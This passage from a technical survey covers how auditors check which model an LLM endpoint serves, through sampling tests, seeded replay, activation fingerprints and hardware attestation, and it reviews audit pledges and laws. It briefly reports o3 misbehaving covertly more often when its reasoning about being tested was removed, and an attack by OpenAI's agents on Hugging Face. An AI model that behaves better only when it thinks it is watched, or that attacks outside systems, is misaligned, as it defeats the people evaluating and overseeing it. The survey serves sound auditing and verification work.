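$$W=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big(u_k-\frac{k-0.5}{n}\Big)^2+\frac{1}{12n}$$

Four evenly spaced positions of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 give the minimum value, 0.021. Positions of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.383, which is too low to be significant at the 5% level with only four prompts. The researchers used 100 prompts.

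This test requires much more of the auditor than of the endpoint. For 100 answers from the API, the auditor generates 10,000 locally with the provider's decoding settings. Scoring them requires the complete ranking of tokens at every position. The test is manageable for a model with 9 billion parameters but expensive for one with 405 billion.

To simulate a provider that substitutes a quantised model for only some requests, the researchers varied the share of substituted requests from none to all and averaged the statistical power over that range. A test that could not detect substitution and had a 5% false alarm rate would score 0.05.

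| Substitute | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

Both tests were nearly useless for detecting 8-bit versions. The rank-based test was much better at detecting hidden system prompts that told a model to ignore its safety training, with scores between 0.858 and 0.895.

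The rank-based test has low sensitivity to small changes, so different hardware rarely causes a false alarm. When the researchers ran the same models on another type of GPU, the test rejected them 6% to 9% of the time. It rejected Llama-3.2-3B at Nebius and Novita more than 95% of the time, and Gemma-2-9B at Nebius 31% of the time. The researchers classed the Gemma result as no significant difference because it was below 50%, but it is about five times the rate for an unaltered copy on another GPU.

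### Quantised models and mixed traffic

Cai and colleagues were more pessimistic about testing models from text alone. They trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of its quantised versions, but the classifiers were right only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

A classifier that judges one answer at a time could still be useful if it were slightly better than chance, because an auditor could combine its judgments over many answers. At 52% accuracy, it would label 52% of a quantised model's answers as quantised, compared with 48% of the original's. The auditor would need about 1,700 answers to tell those rates apart with a 5% chance of error in each direction, but no number of answers would be enough if the accuracy were exactly 50%, since the two rates would be equal.

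They also found that equality tests lose power when a provider mixes a substitute's answers with genuine ones. The MMD formula shows why. If a share $q$ of the answers comes from a substitute $R$, every difference in probability shrinks by a factor of $q$, and the MMD is a sum of squared differences:

$$\text{MMD}\big(P,\,(1-q)P+qR\big)=q^2\,\text{MMD}(P,R)$$

Substituting 10% of the answers therefore reduces the MMD to one hundredth of its value under a complete swap. Since the noise in the estimate is roughly inversely proportional to the number of answers, the auditor needs about 100 times as many. A test that needs 250 answers to detect a complete swap would need about 25,000 to detect a 10% substitution.

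Sampling at temperature zero partly avoids this problem. An auditor can use a local copy to find a prompt for which the promised model gives one token by far the highest probability and a likely substitute does the same for a different token. The promised model would return the same token every time, so a single reply with the other token would be suspicious. If the provider sends a random 10% of requests to the substitute, 29 requests give a 95% chance of at least one such reply. But the auditor has to guess the substitute correctly, and an 8-bit version usually has the same most likely token as the original.

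### Prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied

At temperature zero, a small change to a model usually doesn't alter its output, because the most likely token stays the same. Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely, so that a small change can alter the output. They call these prompts border inputs and their method Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT).

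Suppose a change to the model raises one token's logit by 0.01. The table shows how much that token's probability changes when only two tokens are plausible.

| Temperature | Probability if the tokens were tied | Probability if the token already led by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 → 0.5025 | 0.7311 → 0.7330 |
| 0.1 | 0.500 → 0.525 | 0.99995 → 0.99996 |
| 0.01 | 0.500 → 0.731 | 1 → 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.500 → 0.99995 | 1 → 1 |

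Their theory expresses this as a ratio of signal to noise. For two tokens, if one has probability $p$ at temperature $T$ and the change raises its logit by $\delta$, each sampled token contributes

$$\frac{\delta^2\,p(1-p)}{T^2}$$

With a tie, $p(1-p)$ stays at one quarter at every temperature, so the signal grows without limit as $T$ approaches zero. In this example, keeping both error rates at 5% takes about 430,000 samples at a temperature of 1 but about 43 at 0.01. If there is no tie, the signal vanishes as $T$ approaches zero, because $p(1-p)$ shrinks exponentially, much faster than $1/T^2$ grows.

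Logits can tie exactly only because computers round them. In BF16, numbers between 16 and 32 are multiples of 0.125, so logits of 20.03 and 20.05 both become 20. Nondeterminism then puts one token ahead in some runs and the other in the rest. The same nondeterminism that makes logprobs noisy is useful here, because without it an endpoint at temperature zero would return the same token every time. If a provider removed it by adopting the batch-invariant kernels that Thinking Machines built, an auditor would probably have to look for ties at a slightly higher temperature.

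An auditor can find these prompts without knowing anything about the model. The auditor sends very short random prompts at temperature zero, three times each, and keeps those that produce more than one answer. If two tokens are equally likely, both will appear in three draws three times out of four. In laboratory tests on nine models, between 0.5% and 6% of 20,000 prompts qualified. The researchers needed fewer than 1,500 requests to find one on most of the commercial endpoints they tried.

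The auditor then samples each chosen prompt 50 times to record its usual mix of tokens. For each later check, the auditor takes only three samples on each of five prompts, measures the total variation distance between the new samples and the old mix, and averages it over the prompts. If an even tie hasn't changed, the distance averages about 0.25, because three samples can't split evenly. If the tie has broken, all three samples show the same token and the distance is 0.5. An unchanged prompt gives three identical tokens a quarter of the time, but five unchanged prompts all do so only about once in 1,000 checks.

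The near-tie method, which uses only sampled text, came close to Log Probability Tracking on TinyChange, with an AUROC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. For the same money, Model Equality Testing reached only 0.61, even after the researchers improved it by setting the temperature to zero, and it needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. The near-tie method still scored 0.87 when the model had changed by a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

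This is the strongest evidence that auditors don't need logprobs, at least to detect changes. It also covers many more endpoints. Chauvin and colleagues tried up to 2,000 prompts on each of 131 endpoints and found at least one near-tie on 78% of them. Only 23% of the endpoints in their earlier survey returned logprobs. The two samples are not quite comparable, because the 131 endpoints were inexpensive and had already passed some technical filters.

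Hidden reasoning remains an obstacle. On some reasoning models, the researchers switched off the reasoning or used the first word of the visible reasoning. The method failed on two Amazon Bedrock endpoints that served OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, because they hid the reasoning and returned no usable first word. It would have the same problem with any closed model whose reasoning customers can neither see nor switch off.

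Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of them, a switch from Mistral-7B to a different model. Two others affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected its own customers from that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on January 23, so the researchers suspect the other two companies made a similar swap.

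Eight changes in that time amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, compared with the 0.86 that Chauvin and colleagues measured with logprobs in 2025. Providers did not necessarily make changes more often in 2026, because the earlier study used different endpoints and deliberately ignored small shifts.

Near-ties are so sensitive that a new GPU or a software update could break them as easily as new weights could. They are also of limited use for identifying a model, because a prompt that produces a near-tie at one provider is only modestly more likely to produce one at another provider of the same model (odds ratio 2.4). After a real change, the old ties may be gone, in which case the auditor has to find new ones.

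### Stability Monitor

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that avoids this search by using the same prompts for every endpoint. It makes 800 short requests and converts the text of each response into a vector. The 800 vectors form a fingerprint, and the system takes a new one every few hours.

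To compare two fingerprints, Stability Monitor computes an energy distance for each prompt and adds the results. If $X$ and $X'$ are vectors from one fingerprint and $Y$ and $Y'$ are vectors from the other, the energy distance is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|-\mathbb{E}\|X-X'\|-\mathbb{E}\|Y-Y'\|$$

This has the same structure as the MMD but uses the distance between responses instead of their similarity. The p-value again comes from a permutation test.

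An auditor who checks an endpoint every hour and treats each p-value separately, with a 5% false-alarm rate, would get about one false alarm a day. Stability Monitor instead accumulates evidence with e-values, which average at most 1 if nothing has changed. An e-value can therefore reach 20 by chance no more than one time in 20. Once the total passes a threshold, the system records a change and adopts the newest fingerprint as its baseline. Until then, every comparison uses the same baseline, so an unrepresentative first fingerprint could make many later ones look suspicious.

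The researchers tested the system by altering models on their own server. It detected a different model family, a newer version, new inference software and an 8-bit version of Qwen2.5-14B on the first fingerprint after each change. It needed 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The 8-bit result is encouraging after the failures of the other text tests, and the larger number of responses may explain it. But the paper doesn't report how often the system succeeds over repeated trials or with other models.

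They then monitored Kimi-K2-0905, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, at several providers. In November 2025, Moonshot's own endpoint showed no changes, while nearly every new fingerprint from DeepInfra triggered an alarm. DeepInfra probably did not change its model every few hours, but successive fingerprints could differ if it spread requests across machines with different hardware or settings. Leshin and colleagues accept that such variation makes it harder to distinguish an endpoint that has changed from one that is always somewhat unstable.

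In December, the system reported a change at another provider, Parasail. The company confirmed that it had moved to a different hardware provider after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but the cause was not a switch to a cheaper model.

Fingerprints taken at the same time can also be used to compare providers. In a two-day comparison of Kimi-K2 endpoints, each provider's fingerprints resembled one another more than they resembled any other provider's, so a fingerprint could identify the provider. The system also measures how far each provider's fingerprints are from those of all the others combined. This can single out one provider that serves a different version, but if most providers made the same substitution, the honest one would look like the outlier.

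### Which tests work on closed-weight models

| Method | Compares the endpoint with | Works on closed-weight models? | Answers from the endpoint per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | A reference copy or its own past | Only against its own past | 250 |
| Rank-based uniformity test | A reference copy | No | 100 |
| Near-ties (B3IT) | Its own past | Yes | 15, after a search for near-ties |
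| Stability Monitor | Its own past or other providers | Yes | 800 |

The table is for an outsider who has no trusted source of answers from the closed model. Model Equality Testing needs only text from its reference model, so a developer could supply a sample of genuine answers without revealing weights or logprobs. An auditor could then use the sample to test a cloud company that resells the model. This would not catch a developer that generated the sample with the same substitute it serves to customers.

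The rank-based test requires the promised model to score each answer the endpoint returns, so the sampled answers alone are not enough. If the model's weights are closed, its developer would have to do the scoring or let someone else run the model.

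## Giving access to a trusted auditor

A developer that won't publish its model's weights or probabilities can still show them to an auditor who has agreed to keep them secret. Financial auditors similarly read a company's private records and publish only their conclusions. An auditor who can run the model gets the complete next-token distribution at every position, rather than only the top k tokens. Access to the system prompt and the reasoning tokens as well would remove most of the gaps that hamper outside measurements of rare answers and memorised text.

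An auditor with the weights and the provider's logs can also check answers that customers have already received, by running the promised model over them again, which engineers call re-execution.

### Replaying a logged answer

The auditor feeds the logged prompt and answer to the promised model and works out, at each position, which token the provider's software should have picked. According to *DiFR*, this replay is three to five times as fast as generating the answer.

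The right token depends on chance as well as on the model, so the log should also record the sampling seed, a number that lets anyone reproduce all the software's random draws. Most modern inference software, including vLLM, uses a rule called Gumbel-Max, which is equivalent to laying the probabilities end to end as described earlier. It draws a random number $g_i$ for each token from a bell-shaped curve called the Gumbel distribution, multiplies it by the temperature $T$, adds the result to the token's logit $\ell_i$, and picks the token with the largest sum. Using this distribution ensures that each token is picked with exactly its softmax probability.

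Let $t^*$ be the token the provider returned and $\hat t$ the token the auditor's replay picks. The method that *DiFR* calls Token-DiFR measures the gap between their sums:

$$\delta=(\ell_{\hat t}+T g_{\hat t})-(\ell_{t^*}+T g_{t^*})$$

The table uses the logits from the conference example, a temperature of 1 and one possible set of random numbers.

| Token | Logit | Random number from the seed | Sum | Gap if the provider returned this token |
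|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang | 4 | 0.3 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Rabat | 3 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 0.1 |
| Lisbon | 2 | −0.4 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| The | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.4 |

A small rounding difference between two GPUs could explain the gap of 0.1 if the provider returned "Rabat", but not the gap of 2.7 if it returned "Lisbon". Without the seed, the auditor would have no reason to suspect "Lisbon", because an honest endpoint returns it about 9% of the time.

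The auditor caps very large gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens, and compares the average with those from set-ups known to be honest.

### How many tokens a replay needs

The researchers tested Token-DiFR on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They generated answers of up to 512 tokens to 2,000 prompts in a correct 16-bit set-up, then again with one fault at a time. The faults were 4-bit weights, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, the wrong seed, and 8-bit storage of the model's cache, which holds its calculations for earlier tokens. They also ran correct set-ups on other GPUs to find out how much answers vary without a fault.

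The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the noisiest of the three models. Each figure is an AUROC that counts only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to chance.

| Fault | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.79 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
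| 8-bit cache | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The paper mainly claims an AUROC above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit weights within 300 tokens. This ordinary AUROC includes thresholds with many false alarms, and the stricter figure is 0.977. Small faults take thousands of tokens to detect because a faulty set-up often still produces the right token more than 95% of the time.

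The method missed the temperature change because the honest set-ups already differed from one another just as much. When the auditor used the same type of GPU and the same software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. *DiFR* also claims to detect 8-bit models within a few thousand tokens. That would be a large improvement on the text-only tests, but the paper's main experiments stored only the cache in 8 bits, not the weights.

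An auditor without the seed can instead average the negative logprobs that the promised model gives to the provider's tokens. This takes roughly five to ten times as many tokens for faults such as quantisation, and a provider can fool it. In one experiment, a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 0.89 gave the same average as the promised model at 1.0, so the seedless test did little better than chance. Token-DiFR still detected the swap, because lowering the temperature doesn't restore the particular tokens that the promised model would produce with that seed.

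Replaying with the seed can also reveal errors in the sampling software that wouldn't show up in logprobs recorded before sampling. One of Anthropic's bugs in 2025 was such an error. According to *DiFR*, it stopped the software from picking the most likely tokens, and some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. The researchers simulated a milder bug, in which the software ignored the probabilities for 1% of tokens and chose at random between the top two. On the noisy Qwen model, the average gap didn't reveal this bug, but a score that counted only the very largest gaps detected it reliably with 10,000 tokens.

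### Five providers of Llama 3.1 8B

At temperature zero, a model doesn't choose tokens at random, so anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can replay answers without the provider's help. In November 2025, the researchers sent 2,000 prompts to five companies that hosted Llama 3.1 8B and collected about 500,000 tokens from each. For comparison, they ran the model themselves with 16-bit weights, 8-bit weights, an 8-bit cache and 4-bit weights.

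Groq's score fell between those of the 16-bit model and the 8-bit cache, which fits the nearly 16-bit service it advertised. Silicon Flow advertised an 8-bit model, and its score was close to that of the 8-bit weights. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the 16-bit reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older Llama prompt template and system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. The researchers did not try to separate this effect from other causes, so the scores show that these three companies served something different from the reference, but not that it was worse.

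A dishonest provider could pass this test by using the genuine model only for requests at temperature zero. To check ordinary traffic, the auditor needs the provider to record its seeds and disclose its sampling code. The researchers did not test replay with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a large model by having a small one draft its tokens. They expect it to work if the provider logs some extra data.

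### Fingerprints of a model's activations

A replay needs far fewer tokens if the provider also stores fingerprints, which are compressed records of the model's internal calculations. In Activation-DiFR, the provider makes a fingerprint by multiplying the model's activations at a given token, a list of thousands of numbers, by a random matrix that reduces them to a few. The auditor does the same during the replay and measures the distance between the two fingerprints. On the Qwen model, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUROC of 0.9997, and 16 were enough for the 8-bit cache. This method doesn't need the seed, but the provider has to modify its software to save the fingerprints.

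*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a similar fingerprint. It records the 128 largest activations in the last hidden layer once every 32 tokens, because rounding disturbs large values least. Each record takes up 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full activations of Llama 3.1 8B over 32 tokens. In the paper's tests on three models, the fingerprint detected every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm. *DiFR* reports that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails on small deviations such as quantisation. Even with thresholds fitted to each model, TOPLOC needed about twice as much stored data as Activation-DiFR to detect the 8-bit cache on Llama.

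Neither fingerprint shows that the promised model wrote the text. A provider could generate the answer with a cheaper model and then run the promised model over it to produce the fingerprint, just as it could to forge logprobs. *DiFR* argues that this would save the provider nothing, but the earlier cost estimate suggests that forgery could still cost less than honest service.

All of these replays require the model's weights, so for a closed-weight model, either the auditor has to work inside the provider or the provider has to run the replay under the auditor's supervision.

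### From the audited copy to the served copy

An auditor working inside the provider still has to verify that customers receive the audited model. The provider could give the auditor the genuine model's weights and a log of its answers while serving customers a cheaper model.

The auditor can prevent this by first becoming a customer. The auditor sends ordinary requests from ordinary accounts and saves the replies, then later asks the provider for the matching seeds and replays the saved replies. A good match links the weights to text that left the provider's servers. *IMMACULATE* also has the auditor pose as a customer, but the provider keeps its weights private and proves its calculations cryptographically. By the paper's calculation, the auditor needs about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of catching a provider that cheats on 10% of them, if the test detects only 1% of the cheating and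 raises no false alarms. This assumes that the provider can't tell the auditor's requests from anyone else's.

The provider may treat the auditor's accounts differently from other people's. The auditor can avoid this problem by drawing random entries from the log of live traffic, as long as the provider can't alter the log once it knows which entries were chosen. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system in which the provider publishes a signed receipt for each request, containing cryptographic fingerprints of the request and the answer. The system also fixes the hardware and software so that a replay reproduces the output exactly, so the auditor only has to check whether the two outputs are identical.

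A provider could still leave dishonest answers out of the log. If it omitted a random 5% of requests, 59 secret requests would again give the auditor a 95% chance of exposing the omissions. If it omitted only one customer's requests, the auditor would find all of its own requests in the log, and that customer would have to check the log for theirs.

Random checks also deter cheating if the provider loses something by failing them. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that trained a model using answers generated on strangers' computers. The project checked the answers with TOPLOC, paid for valid batches and penalised invalid ones. It could check only a random sample because the contributors didn't know which answers it would choose.

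Randomly sampling the log for rare interventions is cheap, but it leaves the auditor with false alarms to investigate. An auditor looking for something as rare as Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguards would need about 10,000 answers, as calculated earlier. At 500 tokens each, that is 5 million tokens, which would cost perhaps $15 to replay at the few dollars per million that *DiFR* gives as typical. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per answer, the auditor would also have to investigate about 100 innocent answers.

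Models also change between audits. A weight commitment can show whether the auditor received the same weights each time, and attestation by secure hardware could show what a server had loaded.

### Proposals, pledges and laws

Most plans for giving auditors access aim to do much more than check which model an endpoint serves. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits of a developer's overall safety and security, including its staff, computers and internal use of AI. They define four levels of assurance, the first of which corresponds to the best current practice. They recommend level 2, which gives auditors more private information and relies less on the company's word, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

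They also want an audit's conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change, and they want automated monitoring of API behaviour between full audits. Tracking logprobs or replaying sampled traffic could provide that monitoring.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, the auditing institute Brundage leads, addresses a different problem. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. In an experiment on OpenAI's o3, removing the model's reasoning about being tested raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%. Apollo therefore asks for the raw reasoning, the internal activations, permission to fine-tune the model, and versions with fewer safeguards. It also wants outside evaluators to have the same access as the company's own evaluators, unless the company can show that the outsiders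 don't need it.

The companies made their strongest promises in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give "embedded evaluators" access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House document. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the document includes a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

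On November 16, OpenAI named four organisations for its first phase: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering them saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on need. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce has a six-week pilot. The assessments concern models during training and internal use, so none is meant to check what OpenAI's endpoints serve to customers.

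Governments also have legal powers. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model through its API or other technical means, including source code, to evaluate it. Apollo points out that the Act's code of practice includes logits in the access that a company's own evaluators should have where appropriate. From January 1, 2028, the Illinois law SB 315 will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

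| Proposal or commitment | Would the auditor get probabilities? | Would the auditor check the live service? |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Yes, if the scope includes the model's internals | Yes, by monitoring the API |
| Apollo Research's white-box access | Its minimum list names activations, not logits | No, it concerns safety evaluations |
| Anthropic's pledge | Employee-like access could include them | Possibly, since it covers how models are deployed |
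| OpenAI's first four assessments | Probably, where assessors can run saved models | No |
| White House document | Not specified | Not specified |
| EU AI Act | The Commission could ask for them | Yes, if the Commission tests the public API |
| Illinois SB 315 | A compliance audit need not include them | A compliance audit need not include this |

### Objections about independence

The company under audit often decides who audits it and what they see. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases approves the members of the assessors' teams and can choose which employees they speak to. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's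 internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the assessments and the choice of assessors but concludes that the assessments fall well short of Altman's promise. He adds that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

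Anthropic has a different conflict of interest. It will directly pay its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for funding and access are still unsettled, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would fund their own work. It has also given METR employee-level access. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs.

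A replay depends less on the auditor's judgement than most safety assessments do, because another auditor with the same log, seeds and weights should get nearly the same score. But it depends just as much on who controls the evidence. If the provider chooses which log entries the auditor replays, even an independent auditor will only confirm that those entries are genuine.

### Objections about secrecy and cost

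Companies worry that auditors could reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it removes confidential information but does not seek to approve full reports, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Apollo's terms let it explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

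The companies' concern is reasonable when an auditor reads source code and talks to researchers, but a replay can reveal much less. The weights and logs can stay on an isolated machine at the provider, and the auditor can leave with only a score for each answer. This also helps protect customers' privacy, since software can replay their conversations and the auditor would need to read only the few answers that looked suspicious. However, the auditor must be sure that the isolated machine runs the replay correctly, especially if the provider owns it.

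Auditors need secrecy too, because a provider that knows the test prompts can prepare for them. MINT Research reports that Google could not see the evaluator's prompts in a pilot by AVERI and Google DeepMind. Even so, the evaluator would need other evidence that customers receive the model it tested.

The amount of work required is a more serious objection to broad safety audits than to replays. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that the six people METR had given access to Anthropic cannot audit a frontier laboratory and would struggle even to keep up with its documents. The investigation of the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face supports his concern. According to Mother Jones, the three outside researchers had six days on site and delegated much of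 the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's.

Replaying a few thousand answers takes little compute compared with serving billions, and *IMMACULATE* reports an overhead of about 1% for its more demanding cryptographic version. For a closed model, the larger expense is likely to be paying the people who negotiate access, secure the machine and investigate mismatches. Who should pay them is unsettled. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian says that evaluators still need a viable business model.

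## Hardware attestation with trusted execution environments

An auditor inside a provider can check the servers only while the provider lets them in. Processors with a trusted execution environment (TEE) could do part of this work and let customers check a server every time they connect. A TEE is a hardware-isolated area whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed report of the software it loaded into that area. Several companies now sell access to language models running in TEEs, though mostly to keep customers' data private.

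### One attested request

Attestation relies on hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, and changing a single weight in a model's file produces a different number. For the hash functions in common use, nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash.

Suppose a customer wants to use Llama 3.1 405B from a provider that runs it in a TEE. The steps below combine Cai and colleagues' design for such an endpoint with steps from Imamura's *Attestable Audit* (2026) and from *Mind the Trust Gap*, by Biderman, Narayan and Ré of Stanford's Hazy Research group.

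1. The provider starts a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts. The processor hashes the core of the operating system, the first program that will run and the start-up settings. The result is the machine's measurement.
2. The first program checks the disk, which holds the serving software, against a hash in the start-up settings. A provider that altered the disk would have to change the settings too, and that would change the measurement.
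3. The GPU supplies its own signed report, which shows that it is genuine and running in confidential mode. The GPU and the main processor encrypt the data they exchange.
4. The serving software hashes the model's weights and adds the result to the evidence.
5. The software generates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one inside the TEE.
6. The customer's software sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. The processor signs a report that covers the nonce, the hashes and the public key. Its signing key traces back to a secret that the manufacturer fused into the chip.
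7. The customer's software verifies the signature using the chip maker's certificates and compares the hashes with the values it expects. If they match, it encrypts the prompt so that only the software holding the private key can read it.

If any of these protections is missing, the provider may be able to swap the model.

| Missing protection | What a dishonest provider could do |
|---|---|
| Disk check | Start the approved operating system with altered serving software |
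| GPU report | Send the calculations to a GPU that it can tamper with |
| Weight hash | Run the approved software with a smaller or quantised model |
| Nonce | Present an old report from before it changed the model |
| Comparison with expected values | Present a genuine report about the wrong software |
| Encryption key in the report | Present a report from one honest machine and answer from another |

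A report that left out the key would be especially easy to exploit. A provider could keep one compliant server to produce reports and answer every customer from cheaper machines, and all the signatures would still be genuine. When the report includes the key, the cheaper machines can't decrypt the prompts.

Including the key also makes old reports less useful to a cheat, because the private key normally disappears when the machine shuts down. The nonce matters most to an auditor who collects reports without sending prompts through the encrypted channel.

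The customer has to request a report even if the provider has already checked the machine. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, attestation typically happens once, at start-up, before the machine receives secrets such as the keys that decrypt the weights. This protects the owner of the weights, but it gives a customer who connects later no evidence about the machine answering their requests.

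*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) describes a design that does not need a trusted GPU. The GPU does the heavy calculations, and software in the main processor's TEE verifies the results before using them.

### What a weight hash shows

For an open-weight model, a customer can download a copy and compare its hash with the one in the attestation report. An 8-bit version, which text-based tests mostly failed to detect, has a different hash from the original, just as an unrelated model would. The auditor needs no statistical threshold, and nondeterminism doesn't affect the result, because the hash depends on the stored weights rather than the output.

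The hash has to cover the weights that the model actually uses. Serving software can load a 16-bit file and then convert it to 8 bits, so a customer who checked only the file's hash would miss the conversion. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), a fellowship project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that hashing the weights too early in loading can miss relevant properties of the model. A badly specified scheme could give two very different models the same hash without anyone breaking the hash function.

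Outsiders cannot hash a closed-weight model themselves because they do not have its weights. Cai and colleagues suggest treating the model's name as an alias for one fixed hash, so customers can check that the name always refers to the same weights. But a matching hash shows only that, in Imamura's words, "something with this digest is running". If a developer advertised a large model but served a small one from launch, the hash would never change and every check would pass.

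Log Probability Tracking has the same limit, but unlike logprobs, the hash changes only when the weights change. Researchers who saw a shift in the logprobs but no change in the hash could rule out new weights and look for a change in the hardware, software or prompt.

A hash also makes evaluations more useful to customers. An evaluator can test a closed model through an attested endpoint and publish the results with the weight hash. A customer who later receives the same hash knows that the same weights are running, although neither the customer nor the evaluator has seen them. The evaluator doesn't need special access if the provider attests its ordinary endpoint.

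Imamura proposes running the evaluation itself in a TEE. The developer would supply the secret weights, and publicly inspectable software would hash them, run a benchmark and sign a report linking the hash to the score. The developer could run many tests and publish only the good results, so Imamura recommends that customers specify in advance which tests they require. So far, the prototype has only checked Python code for security flaws, which is much less demanding than evaluating a language model.

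Publishing a hash reveals practically nothing about the weights, because nobody could guess billions of them and check the guess against the hash. But it does show when the developer changes them, since even a tiny update produces a new hash. The evaluator's result doesn't apply to the updated weights, so someone has to repeat the test.

### Who publishes the expected values and inspects the code

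A customer can check a report only if someone trustworthy has published the values it should contain. Usually the software's developer does this, which is a problem if the developer is also the company under audit. Customers can compute the expected values themselves if the serving software is open source and its build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles it gets exactly the same program. But according to Gloria Z, reproducible builds are not yet the norm. A common alternative is to have an outside service, such as GitHub Actions, build the program and certify which source code it used.

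Someone also has to read the serving code, so Cai and colleagues' design requires it to be open source, while the weights can stay private. A developer may refuse to publish proprietary serving software. Imamura's design would let them build the program in a TEE, which would sign a report linking the hash of the secret source code to the hash of the finished program. A trusted auditor could then inspect the source code and publish its hash without revealing the code to customers.

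The measurement covers a hidden system prompt if the prompt is stored on the measured disk or in the start-up settings. If the software fetches the prompt from elsewhere after starting, the provider can change the prompt without affecting the report. Gloria Z notes that an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system by the security company Trail of Bits identified incomplete measurement as a major source of vulnerabilities. Feature flags, environment variables and command-line options can change what a program does, so Tinfoil, a company that runs models in TEEs, includes a configuration file in its measurement.

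Changes to logits and sampling settings happen inside the serving software, so someone reading the code could find them. Legitimate serving software also has features that alter logits, such as the logit bias setting, so the reader has to check who can turn them on and whether they would change the measurement. Attestation would expose hidden interventions, such as the safeguards Anthropic briefly planned for Claude Fable 5, only if the provider let someone inspect the relevant code and settings.

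Routers are harder to cover because they often run on separate machines. If a customer's encrypted connection ends at the model's TEE, a server in between can't add instructions to the prompt. If the connection ends at a router, the router needs its own attestation and has to check the machine it forwards the prompt to. Phala's product page *Private Inference* describes a system of this kind, in which the customer's connection to the router and the router's connection to the model each use a key that appears in a hardware report.

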